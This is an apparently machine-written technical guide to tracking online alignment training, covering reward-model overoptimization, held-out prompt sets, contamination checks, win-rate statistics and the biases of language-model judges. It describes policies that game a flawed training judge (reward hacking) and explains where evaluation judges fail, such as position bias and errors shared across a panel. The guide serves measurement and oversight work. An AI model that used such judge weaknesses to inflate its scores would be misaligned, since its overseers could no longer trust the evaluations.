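# Tracking online alignment training with a separate judge: held-out prompts, metrics and agreement with human labels

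## Why the training score cannot measure its own success

Online alignment training adjusts a language model that has already learned to produce text. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a scorer rates them, and an algorithm changes the model's weights to make highly rated answers more likely. This cycle repeats, often for hundreds or thousands of steps. "Online" means that the answers come from the current model rather than from a dataset collected beforehand. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the scorer is a second model trained on people's choices between answers.

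The policy is the language model being trained, and a checkpoint is a copy of it saved at one step. The training judge scores the policy's answers, and its score is the training reward. The judge may be a reward model (a network that outputs one number per answer) or a language model that applies a prompt or a rubric (a list of weighted criteria).

The training reward usually rises because the algorithm is designed only to raise it, so the reward curve is weak evidence of whether the answers have improved.

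### One training step

For each prompt, such as a request to summarize a forum post, the policy samples several answers. The training judge scores each one, and the algorithm raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected. The common algorithms differ mainly in how they set the expected score and how much they let one update change the policy.

PPO (proximal policy optimization), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), compares each score with the score a learned value model predicted. It also clips its objective, so that moving an answer's probability far from its previous value brings no extra gain. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the value model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with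 scores 2, 3, 3 and 4 would get −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, and the update would make the last answer more likely and the first less likely. Online DPO (direct preference optimization) samples two answers, has the judge choose one, and raises its probability relative to the other. Hugging Face's *TRL*, an open-source training library, includes GRPO as a standard trainer and marks PPO and online DPO as experimental.

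In each case, the policy learns about quality only through the judge. If the judge overrates long answers, the update favors long answers and the training reward rises as a result. Yet the manual page for the library's *Online DPO Trainer* advises users to check progress on the reward graph, where a rising trend "indicates that the model is improving and generating better responses over time". Later, the same page reports a test in which a different model, GPT-4o mini, compares finished summaries with reference summaries. The smallest model's win rate rises from 33% before online DPO to 62.6% after. This is better evidence of improvement than the reward graph because it doesn't rely on the training judge.

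### How human choices become a number

A reward model starts from comparisons. People see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. To turn such picks into scores, the usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores r:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes nothing. A reward of 3.2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and the raw scores of two reward models are not comparable.

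The reward model has seen a finite number of comparisons, mostly between answers that earlier models wrote. The policy will drift away from those answers, and the standard measure of the drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and its starting point π₀,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average over answers y sampled from π of log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

The KL divergence is zero when the policy and the starting model have identical distributions. At a KL of 3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the policy's answers are typically about e³ ≈ 20 times more likely under the policy than under the starting model. Many training setups subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to limit how far the policy moves from the starting model.

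### An experiment with a known truth

Measuring how far the training reward strays from real quality would take a great many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labelers with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used 90,000 of those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against the proxies while tracking the gold model's scores.

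They optimized using PPO, with no KL penalty in the main runs, and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling does not change the weights. The policy generates n answers, and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Its KL divergence can be calculated directly from n as log n − (n − 1)/n.

In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept going up. The field calls this overoptimization. One riddle from the experiment gives a feel for it: what is full of holes but still holds water? With n = 10, the proxy chose "A sponge", which the gold model rated at 0.48. With n = 100 it chose an answer about tornadoes. The proxy score had climbed from 0.23 to 0.90, and the gold score had dropped to −0.34. (Single prompts are noisy. At n = 30,000 the winner was a pothole, with a respectable gold score. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.)

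Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that these two formulas fit the gold score, measured from a starting value of zero:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the gain decays. Both depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n formula was chosen from data up to n = 1,000 and then checked up to n = 60,000, so its values above n = 1,000 were real predictions. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold close to d = 0, because its slope there is infinite.

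The gold score peaks where its derivative with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n, the derivative is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is β · e^(α/β − 1). The gold score returns to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at e ≈ 2.72 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

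Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.5 in a reinforcement learning run, and suppose the training reward simply equals d. (The numbers are invented, but a roughly straight line in d is what the experiments tend to show.)

| d | KL (nats) | Training reward | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 4.00 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 6.00 | 0.62 |
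| 7.39 | 54.6 | 7.39 | 0.00 |

The training reward does not visibly change at 2.72. The gap between the columns also opens well before the gold score starts to fall, and at the peak half of the apparent gain is already false. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to steps. A run of this kind whose quality peaked at step 1,000 would be back at its starting quality around step 2,700, even though its training reward would be the highest so far.

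In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not change the best gold score available at a given KL. *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, states instead that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to training settings, so the question is best treated as open.

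### Why the curve bends, and when it does not

Random error in the proxy is not enough to make true quality fall. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable, each extra point of proxy score adds half a point of true quality on average, however high the score goes. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mostly to answers outside the range the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may have been better within that range, but the proxy keeps rewarding length long after extra length has stopped helping.

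The same rise and fall in quality has appeared well beyond the original setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found it in DPO and two related methods, all of which train without a separate reward model. The study measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts on summaries. Runs with a loose KL limit did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which used a rubric as the training judge, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined while the training judge's score climbed to 72%.

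The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) goes too far in claiming that enough training against any flawed scorer will eventually lower real quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a counterexample. A judge that adds the same constant to every score is wrong about every answer but still ranks them all correctly, so optimizing against it does no harm. Real quality can also improve steadily, decline immediately, or decline and then recover. The training reward can rise in all of these cases, so how real quality changes has to be measured in each run.

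The amount of preference data also matters, and Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In a simplified model with normally distributed quality, they prove that the true gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K is at most

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of quality among answers and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further drift from the starting model buys nothing that the data can support. The logarithm makes this a severe limit: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 justifies only about six more nats. The bound accounts for a ceiling and not for a fall, which remains an empirical finding.

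In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels. The best achievable gold score closely followed √(log M), with R² between 0.95 and 0.99, though plain log M fit about as well for the smallest proxy. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, and have not yet tested the law with human preferences or actual policy training.

### Two judges from one set of comparisons

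A real training run has no gold model, but a team can build a separate judge from ordinary human comparisons. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They used one model to supply the reward during training and the other only to score the policy. They repeated this for seven policy sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and scored every policy with judge models of seven sizes.

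Early in training the two scores agreed closely. After about 150,000 training samples they diverged, with the model that supplied the reward giving the higher score. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. Raw scores from two reward models are not comparable, so Bai and colleagues first subtracted each model's mean score on a common set of several thousand held-out samples. Without a correction like this, the judge gap (the training judge's score minus the second judge's score on the same answers) could come entirely from the two models' different zero points.

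They call the experiments inconclusive because both models learned from the same kinds of raters and answers, and so may fail in the same places. A widening gap is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a gap near zero is much weaker evidence that training is going well.

Crowdworkers' verdicts from a later run support the same conclusion. The crowdworkers preferred the later checkpoints, but by clearly less than the reward model's scores implied. Part of this gap arose because they saw whole conversations with the policy, while the reward model had scored only single replies at the end of older conversations.

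### Overoptimization and overfitting

Bai and colleagues describe the parting of their two scores as overfitting, and the comparison with a training set and a test set is natural. The two problems still call for different checks. In ordinary overfitting, as Lambert explains, a model does well on the examples it trained on and worse on new examples of the same task, by the same measure. In overoptimization the policy really does get better at earning the score, on new prompts too, and the score has come apart from what people wanted. (Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a special case of the broader problem, with the score on a finite sample as the flawed proxy.)

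New prompts alone will not expose overoptimization, because a policy that has learned to write long, confident answers for a judge that scores them highly will get high scores from that judge on any prompt. Using a new judge on the old prompts can miss overfitting, since the policy may have learned those particular prompts. Scoring the same held-out answers with both judges separates the two problems. A lower score from the training judge on held-out prompts than on comparable training prompts suggests overfitting, while a growing gap between the two judges' scores on the same held-out answers suggests overoptimization.

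An evaluation harness that runs beside the training and covers both problems has these parts:

- held-out prompts, on which neither the policy nor the training judge ever trains
- reference responses, one frozen answer per held-out prompt, usually from the starting policy
- an evaluation judge, a separate reward model or language model that scores checkpoints and never supplies reward
- a log for every checkpoint with the training reward, the KL divergence, the judge gap and the win rate, which is the share of held-out prompts where the new answer beats the reference response, ties counting half
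- fresh human labels on the current checkpoint's answers, from people who have not seen the judge's verdicts
- an anchor set of old answers with frozen human labels, which the evaluation judge scores again at intervals to reveal changes in the judge itself
- a statistical correction that uses the human labels to adjust the judge's win rate
- an alarm for scores that rise while agreement with people falls, and a set of deliberately planted flaws for testing it
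- a plan, agreed before the run, for what to do when the alarm fires

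## Building the held-out prompt sets

Held-out prompts have two uses that conflict. A team has to score checkpoints often to steer a run, but each decision it bases on a set of prompts makes later scores on that set a little too flattering. Prompts like the training prompts also reveal nothing about other tasks. Three sets deal with both problems:

- The in-domain set has prompts from the same sources as the training prompts, in about the same proportions.
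- The out-of-domain set has prompts from another source or subject, such as customer emails for a run that trains on forum posts.
- The sealed set mixes both kinds. Nobody scores it until a final decision, such as which checkpoint to release.

| Set | When to score it | High or rising win rate | Low or falling win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | Every evaluated checkpoint | Answers to familiar requests are improving, as far as the evaluation judge can detect | If the training reward is still rising, probable overoptimization |
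| Out-of-domain | Every checkpoint, or every few | The improvement carries over to other tasks | The policy is losing other skills, or has learned habits that suit only the training prompts |
| Sealed | Once, on the last few candidates | The gain holds on prompts that influenced no decision | If the open sets scored higher, part of their gain came from selection |

A rising in-domain score with a flat out-of-domain score is often acceptable, because the policy has just learned its training tasks. If the out-of-domain score falls, somebody should read the answers, because the score alone doesn't show whether the policy has forgotten skills or is exploiting scoring errors. The late decline in *Rubric Dropout*'s gold score, for instance, appeared on out-of-domain prompts.

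The sealed set exists because the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate that checkpoint's true win rate. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true win rate of 50%. A team scores each on the same 300 prompts, and the verdicts for any two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.5. The best score will average about 54% by chance alone.

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, measured a larger effect of this kind. Their optimizer rewrote an agent's instructions instead of changing a model's weights. It chose the best of seven candidates using 24 validation tasks, on which the winner scored 0.202 higher than the original on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain on 500 held-out tasks was 0.079. Nearly half of the winning instructions consisted of memorized answers to training questions, but the gain on those exact questions was only 0.090, so the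 researchers attribute the drop to selection on a small set with a noisy judge. Two repeats with other random seeds produced gaps of 0.160 and 0.034 between validation and held-out gains, so there is no standard correction to subtract from a validation gain.

Someone outside the training team should hold the sealed set. The US standards agency NIST (2026) offers an institutional version of this arrangement, testing volunteers' models on blind data in a closed environment. Once a team has used a sealed set to choose between candidates and then resumed training, that set becomes an ordinary open set, and the team needs a new sealed set for its next decision.

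### Keeping training data out

Leakage, or contamination, means that evaluation prompts also appear in training data. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes a symptom in some models that had trained on benchmark problems with only the numbers changed. Their benchmark scores could rise during reinforcement learning with random rewards, which should teach them nothing.

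Leakage also happens to careful teams. The science runs in *Rubric Dropout* used 703 validation prompts from ResearchQA, a collection of research questions, but the training dataset had also been built from ResearchQA. Only 368 of the prompts were absent from the training data. Because the researchers had saved the policy's responses, they could recompute every score on those 368 without repeating the runs. The trends on the full set were the same but slightly weaker.

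Splitting a dataset row by row can put closely related prompts in both the training and held-out sets. If each conversation takes up five rows, one per turn, and a random 10% of rows are held out, nearly every held-out turn will have another turn from the same conversation in the training set. The split has to keep together all turns of a conversation, all questions about one document, and all prompts from one template. Lumer and colleagues grouped their tasks by source article and assigned whole groups, so their 500 held-out tasks covered 254 topics that appeared nowhere else.

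A workable procedure is:

1. Label each prompt with its group (conversation, document, user or template), and merge groups that contain near-duplicates of each other.
2. Assign whole groups at random to training, the in-domain set or the sealed set. Take out-of-domain prompts from sources that training doesn't use.
3. Standardize case and spacing, then look for exact matches between the held-out prompts and the training data.
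4. Search for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or word pieces. Common choices are 8 and 13.
5. Use embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) to find each held-out prompt's closest neighbors in the training data. Have a language model decide which pairs are really the same request, and check a sample by hand.
6. Repeat the last three steps on the training judge's own data.
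7. Record hashes of the final sets.

The later steps are worth the trouble because simple matching misses most leaks. Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, compared several removal rules with human labels on pairs of math problems, one from a training corpus and one from a benchmark. These are the results for corpora that played no part in tuning the rules:

| Rule | Flagged pairs that were real leaks | Known leaks found |
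|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 100% | 7% |
| Exact match or shared word sequences | 70% | 30% |
| The same, or embedding similarity of at least 0.95 | 82% | 63% |
| The same, or embedding similarity of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% |
| Language model decides on likely pairs | 98% | 98% |

"Known leaks" covers only pairs that the search had already found, so every figure in the last column is optimistic for a whole corpus. On the data used to tune the rules, the language model's 98% precision falls to 81% if every pair that the reviewers found uncertain counts as a false alarm.

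Xin counts a problem with changed numbers as a different problem, while *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats it as a source of contamination. A harness can use the stricter definition because it can drop the held-out prompt without changing the training data. Dropping 50 prompts out of 1,000 reduces precision very little. But a loose similarity threshold with no second check would remove most ordinary requests and leave mainly unusual ones in the in-domain set.

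Open-ended prompts need a different test, since "write a report on" may appear in thousands of unrelated requests. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) removed a training prompt if it matched an evaluation prompt exactly, or if the two shared both n-grams and something specific, such as a quoted title, a named entity or a long passage. This removed only 27 of 12,999 prompts. In a whole training corpus, even a low match rate can mean many documents. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes a search for 8-grams that found matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any dataset, yet the team removed 88,625 documents. This search would miss paraphrased or translated prompts.

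The held-out prompts should also be checked against the training judge's data. A reward model that has learned from people's verdicts on a held-out prompt will probably score answers to it more accurately than answers to a new prompt, which would make the judge gap on that prompt misleadingly small. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) removed training comparisons that shared a 13-gram with a benchmark prompt, though about 23% of the flagged comparisons were false alarms. A second search, of the prompts and both answers, looked for shared sequences of 5 to 13 words and found no further real leaks. If the training judge is a language model with a rubric, the check should cover the rubric and any examples in its instructions. Prompts used to tune the evaluation judge also have to stay out of the held-out sets.

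A hash is a short string computed from a text, and changing a single character of the text changes it completely. The team should store a hash for each standardized prompt, next to its group, source and date, and one for each whole file, including the reference responses. The training code can then reject any prompt whose hash is on the list. Recording a hash of the sealed set before the run also lets anyone verify later that nobody swapped the prompts. Hashes of whole texts catch only exact copies, but *K2-Horizon* hashed each n-gram, which also catches partial copies. Its log gives the file and line of every match, so others can review a removal.

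### Strata, and what an average conceals

A stratum is a subgroup of prompts that gets its own score. In this invented example, a set of 1,000 prompts has four strata, and training has made one of them much worse:

| Stratum | Prompts | Win rate at step 1,000 | Win rate at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 500 | 55% | 57% |
| Writing | 250 | 58% | 60% |
| Code | 200 | 52% | 54% |
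| Medical and self-harm | 50 | 60% | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 55.4% | 55.8% |

The overall score can rise slightly even when the win rate on the most sensitive prompts halves. In Lumer and colleagues' experiment, the mean improved clearly, but 147 of the 500 held-out tasks got worse. Splitting the score by rubric criterion is useful too. In *Rubric Dropout*, the run that randomly dropped half of each medical rubric passed 52.3% of criteria after 600 steps, against 48.7% for the ordinary run. The difference was almost 13 points on awareness of the patient's context and half a point on communication.

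Task, difficulty and risk are the most useful ways to divide the prompts. Difficulty matters because exploitation can be confined to hard prompts, as it was in one experiment with planted flaws, but difficulty is harder to define than task or risk. The starting policy's win rate can't measure it, because the policy wins about half the time against its own reference responses on easy and hard prompts alike. The share of rubric criteria that the policy's answers meet is a better measure. These answers should be sampled separately from the reference responses. Otherwise the "hard" stratum will collect prompts whose reference response happened to be bad, and any later checkpoint will appear to improve on those prompts.

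A prompt set for measuring risk should contain a larger share of borderline cases than occurs naturally. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analyzed a safety benchmark in which 94% of ratings were "safe". Nearly all the variation came from the remaining 6%, where judges disagreed. A random sample would consist mostly of prompts whose ratings won't change.

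Small strata give imprecise scores. With 50 prompts, a win rate of 60% has a 95% interval of about ±14 points, enough to reveal the collapse in the table but not a ten-point decline. The remedy is to oversample the stratum and correct for this in the average. If W is a stratum's share of real use, p its win rate and n its number of prompts, then

overall win rate = Σ W · p, with standard error √(Σ W² · p(1 − p)/n).

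With 300 medical and self-harm prompts, the interval in that stratum shrinks to about ±5.5 points, and the stratum still contributes 5% of the overall score. Dividing the set too finely makes the intervals too wide. Five tasks, three levels of difficulty and two levels of risk make 30 combinations, so a set of 1,000 has only about 33 prompts for each, with an interval of ±17 points. It is usually better to report results separately by task, by difficulty and by risk than for every combination.

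The usual formula for confidence intervals relies on a normal approximation that gets worse as samples shrink. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns against using either this formula or the bootstrap (which recomputes the score on many random resamples) with fewer than 100 items. The accompanying package, evalstats, chooses a method based on sample size and data type, and reports no statistics below 15 items.

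### How many prompts

Statistically, the held-out prompts are a random sample of all the prompts the team cares about. For a win rate p on n independent prompts, the 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

At a 50% win rate, the 95% confidence interval is ±5.7 points with 300 prompts and ±3.1 with 1,000. Halving the interval takes four times as many prompts. Ties narrow it slightly because each counts as half a win, which is close to the average score. If 20% of the comparisons are ties, the interval with 300 prompts is ±5.1 points.

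The harness mostly needs differences between checkpoints, and here it matters a great deal whether both checkpoints answered the same prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the reason. If s is the score on one prompt, the variance of the difference between checkpoints A and B is

Var(s_B − s_A) = Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 · Cov(s_A, s_B).

Evaluating both checkpoints on the same prompts usually makes the covariance between their win rates positive, because both tend to win on the same ones. Subtracting one win rate from the other then removes the noise they share. The covariance is zero if each checkpoint gets different prompts.

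Suppose A wins on 150 of 300 prompts and B on 165, a gain of five points. Treating the two results as separate samples gives an interval of ±8.0, so the gain could easily be chance. Now suppose the team looks at individual prompts and finds that B turned 30 losses into wins and 15 wins into losses, with the other 255 verdicts unchanged. The paired interval is ±4.3 points, and the gain is distinguishable from zero. The table gives the half-width of the interval, in points, for win rates near 50%:

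| Prompts | One checkpoint | Difference, separate prompts | Difference, same prompts, correlation 0.5 | Difference, same prompts, correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 | 13.9 | 9.8 | 7.6 |
| 300 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 3,000 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The column for 0.5 is a reasonable default. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared models in pairs across many benchmarks and found that the paired interval for a difference was usually about as wide as the interval for one model alone. Checkpoints from a single run may well be more alike than the models in those pairs. But all of Wang's data came from tests with right and wrong answers, so a team should measure the correlation in its own win rates.

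An interval of ±5.7 doesn't mean that the harness will reliably notice a six-point drop. Miller gives the number of prompts needed to detect a true difference δ with 80% probability, at a 5% rate of false positives:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · v / δ²,

where v is the variance of the per-prompt difference. With v = 0.25, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, a five-point drop takes about 785 prompts and a three-point drop about 2,180. A set of 300 reliably detects only drops of eight points or more. Miller's own example needs 969 prompts for three points, but it assumes graded scores with no randomness in the answers, so v is only 1/9. For win rates from single answers, 1,000 prompts per open set is a sensible starting point, with more if small declines matter.

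Adding prompts does not correct the judge's errors, so a very large set may only give a precise estimate of one judge's scores. In two of Messing's applications, conventional standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than standard errors that also accounted for the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions.

A smooth curve is another poor guide to precision. Every checkpoint answers the same prompts, so if those prompts happen to make the policy look better than it is, all the points shift together and the curve stays smooth. Wang makes this objection to training curves in general, but accepts them where randomness in the answers is the larger source of noise, as it usually was in the benchmarks. Averaging over checkpoints helps in that case. When Wang compared two training runs on 500 software problems, the difference was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per problem, and 3.5 after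 averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints. In a harness, however, this averaging makes it harder to see when quality changed direction.

### Several answers to one prompt

Sampling four answers to each of 300 prompts yields 1,200 verdicts, but not 1,200 independent ones. If a prompt is easy for the policy, all four answers will tend to win. With K answers per prompt, the variance of the average score is

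(variance between prompts + variance within prompts / K) / n,

and only the second part shrinks as K grows. Miller works through a case where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts. The variance is then 1/12 between prompts and 1/6 within them. Four answers to each of 300 prompts give an interval of ±4.0 points. Treating the 1,200 verdicts as independent would give ±2.8, which is what 1,200 different prompts would really provide. Even unlimited answers to the same 300 prompts would leave ±3.3. New prompts are therefore the better use of judge calls, unless good prompts are scarce.

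The simplest safeguard is to average the answers to each prompt first, and then calculate the interval from the 300 averages. Related prompts, such as several turns of one conversation or paraphrases of one question, call for a clustered standard error:

SE = (1/n) · √( Σ over clusters of (Σ within the cluster of (s − mean score))² ).

The clustered formula sums the deviations within each cluster before squaring them, so the standard error grows when scores in a cluster rise and fall together. For 300 prompts in 100 groups of three, the interval is ±5.7 points if scores within a group are unrelated, ±8.0 if their correlation is 0.5, and ±9.8 if they always agree. On three real benchmarks, Miller found clustered standard errors 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05 times as large as the naive ones. Another option is to bootstrap whole questions instead of single rows, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting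 Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does for paraphrases. Comparisons between checkpoints need both pairing and clustering, which means applying the clustered formula to per-prompt differences. *evalci* (2026) describes an open-source Python library for such comparisons.

### Refreshing the prompts

Held-out prompts can become less useful over time because the team discovers a leak, users start asking for different things, or the policy wins so often that there is little left to measure. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, advises evaluators to check for this last problem, since a test that is too easy cannot distinguish between good models. A set also becomes less reliable as the team repeatedly uses it to make decisions, even if no prompt ever leaks. For most runs, it makes sense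 to keep the sets fixed during the run and refresh them between runs, except after a leak, when they may need to be refreshed sooner.

If a team changes every prompt at once, scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable. Wang compares this to two students who sit different years' exams, where the one who scored 60% may only have had the easier paper. A team can avoid the problem by replacing part of the set and comparing checkpoints across the change on the prompts that remain. If it replaces 250 of 1,000 prompts, the other 750 still give a paired interval of ±3.6 points at a correlation of 0.5, only slightly wider than the ±3.1 from the full set.

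New prompts need reference responses from the same starting policy, with the same sampling settings, so the team has to keep that checkpoint. The judge and its instructions must also stay the same during the overlap, when the team scores several saved checkpoints on both versions of the set. The starting policy can't be used for this comparison because it scores about 50% on any set. Suppose a checkpoint from the middle of the run wins 58% on the old version and 57% on the new one, while the latest checkpoint wins 66% and 58%. A difference in difficulty alone would rarely appear so suddenly. If the 8-point gap is larger than its interval, the late gains on the old prompts more likely came from leakage or repeated selection, and the win rate on the new version is more reliable.

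When the gaps are small and steady, the team can join the two curves by shifting one of them by the average gap. With two entirely separate sets of 1,000 prompts, a shift estimated from a single checkpoint is uncertain by about ±4.4 points, and testing more checkpoints on the same prompts only partly reduces this uncertainty. The chart should therefore mark the date of the change and show both versions over the overlap.

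## Choosing and configuring the evaluation judge

The type of evaluation judge determines what each verdict costs and which errors to expect.

| Judge | Output | Cost | Typical errors | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | One number per answer | One pass through the network, with no text to generate | Overrates long answers; unreliable on answers unlike its training data | Frequent scoring of many answers |
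| Language model comparing two answers | A, B or tie | Two calls per prompt, one for each order | Favors a position, extra length or heavy formatting | The main win rate |
| Language model grading one answer | A grade, such as 1 to 10 | One call per answer | Gives many answers the same grade, which hides small differences | Minimum standards, such as safety |
| Rubric grader | Met or not met, for each criterion | One call per answer, or one per criterion | Misses qualities the rubric leaves out; sensitive to its wording | Tasks with checkable requirements |
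| Panel of judges | A vote or an average | The sum of its members' costs | Errors that its members share | Release decisions |

For most runs, a language model comparing two answers is the best main judge because its verdicts give the win rate directly. A scalar reward model adds little compute and scores the new answer and the reference response separately, so their order can't affect the result. But if the training judge is also a reward model and was trained on similar comparisons, both may overrate the same answers.

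More than one format is worth trying. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had language models either pick the best of four answers or rate each answer separately, and reported results from whichever format worked better for each model. A team can run the same comparison on human-labeled pairs that stay out of the held-out sets.

Using a judge to compare responses at each checkpoint is affordable. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists 21 judges that cost between $0.15 and $5 per million input tokens in April 2026. If each comparison takes 1,500 input tokens, scoring 1,000 prompts with the responses in both orders costs between $0.45 and $15 per checkpoint, plus the cost of any text the judge writes.

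A panel adds less information than its size suggests. If J judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of such judges is worth more than two. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, also prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all of them share, so a unanimous panel still needs checking against people.

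### Four layers of independence

The evaluation judge is useful only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the training judge. It can differ in four ways:

- **Weights.** Separately trained weights remove errors peculiar to one training run. A copy of the training judge, or an earlier checkpoint of it, gives almost no independence.
- **Training data.** The judge should learn from different comparisons, ideally with different raters and different models' answers. Separate halves of one dataset, as in Bai and colleagues' experiment, give only weak independence. A judge trained on the training judge's verdicts inherits its errors.
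- **Model family.** Models from one developer tend to share pretraining data and methods. Afrin and Shihab cite evidence from Eisenstein and colleagues that ensembles benefit more from differences that arise before reward-model training than from differences introduced during it.
- **Prompt.** New instructions or a new rubric can remove a loophole in the wording, but the same model with a new prompt has the same gaps in its knowledge.

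An evaluation judge should differ from the training judge in all four layers where possible, and family is the layer most worth the effort. It should also come from a different family than the policy, because the training judge often can't. In Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments, reward models built on a different starting model from the policy's often failed to improve the policy, even when they scored well on the benchmark. The policy and the training judge are therefore likely to be related. Even a judge from another family may share some of their errors.

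### Position bias

A judge has position bias if it tends to favor the answer in a particular position, regardless of content. Norman and colleagues showed judges each pair in both orders and measured how far the first position's win rate was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. The two most biased judges were highly consistent when they repeated the same comparison, so repeatability is poor evidence that a judge is fair.

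The bias also depends on the task. In those tests, which used general chat questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from even. On summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) recorded 908 pairs for which the same model's verdict depended on the order. The model chose the second position both times in 794 of those pairs, and the first position both times in only one.

The layout of the prompt can change which position a judge favors. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles. When the judges had to choose a winner, they chose the same position in both orders of the summaries for between 24% and 53% of pairs. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article. Moving the article from the end of the prompt to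 the beginning reversed the bias of three judges.

The standard countermeasure is to run each comparison in both orders. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) separates preference from position bias with a five-point scale, from +2 when the first answer is much better to −2 when the second is. Let v₁ be the verdict with the new answer first and v₂ the verdict with it second. Then

preference for the new answer = (v₁ − v₂)/2, and position bias = (v₁ + v₂)/2.

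If the judge calls the first answer slightly better both times, the preference is 0 and the position bias is 1. If the verdicts are +2 and 0, the preference and the position bias are both 1. With simple verdicts of A or B, the equivalent rule counts a pair as a tie when the two orders produce different winners.

This rule keeps position bias from favoring either side, but it pulls the win rate toward 50%. Suppose the verdict reverses on a share f of prompts, and the new answer wins a share w of the others. Then

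win rate = f/2 + (1 − f)w.

With w = 65% and f = 40%, the win rate is 59%. If f falls to 20% at a later checkpoint, the win rate rises to 62% with no change in w. The harness should therefore log the share of reversals next to the win rate.

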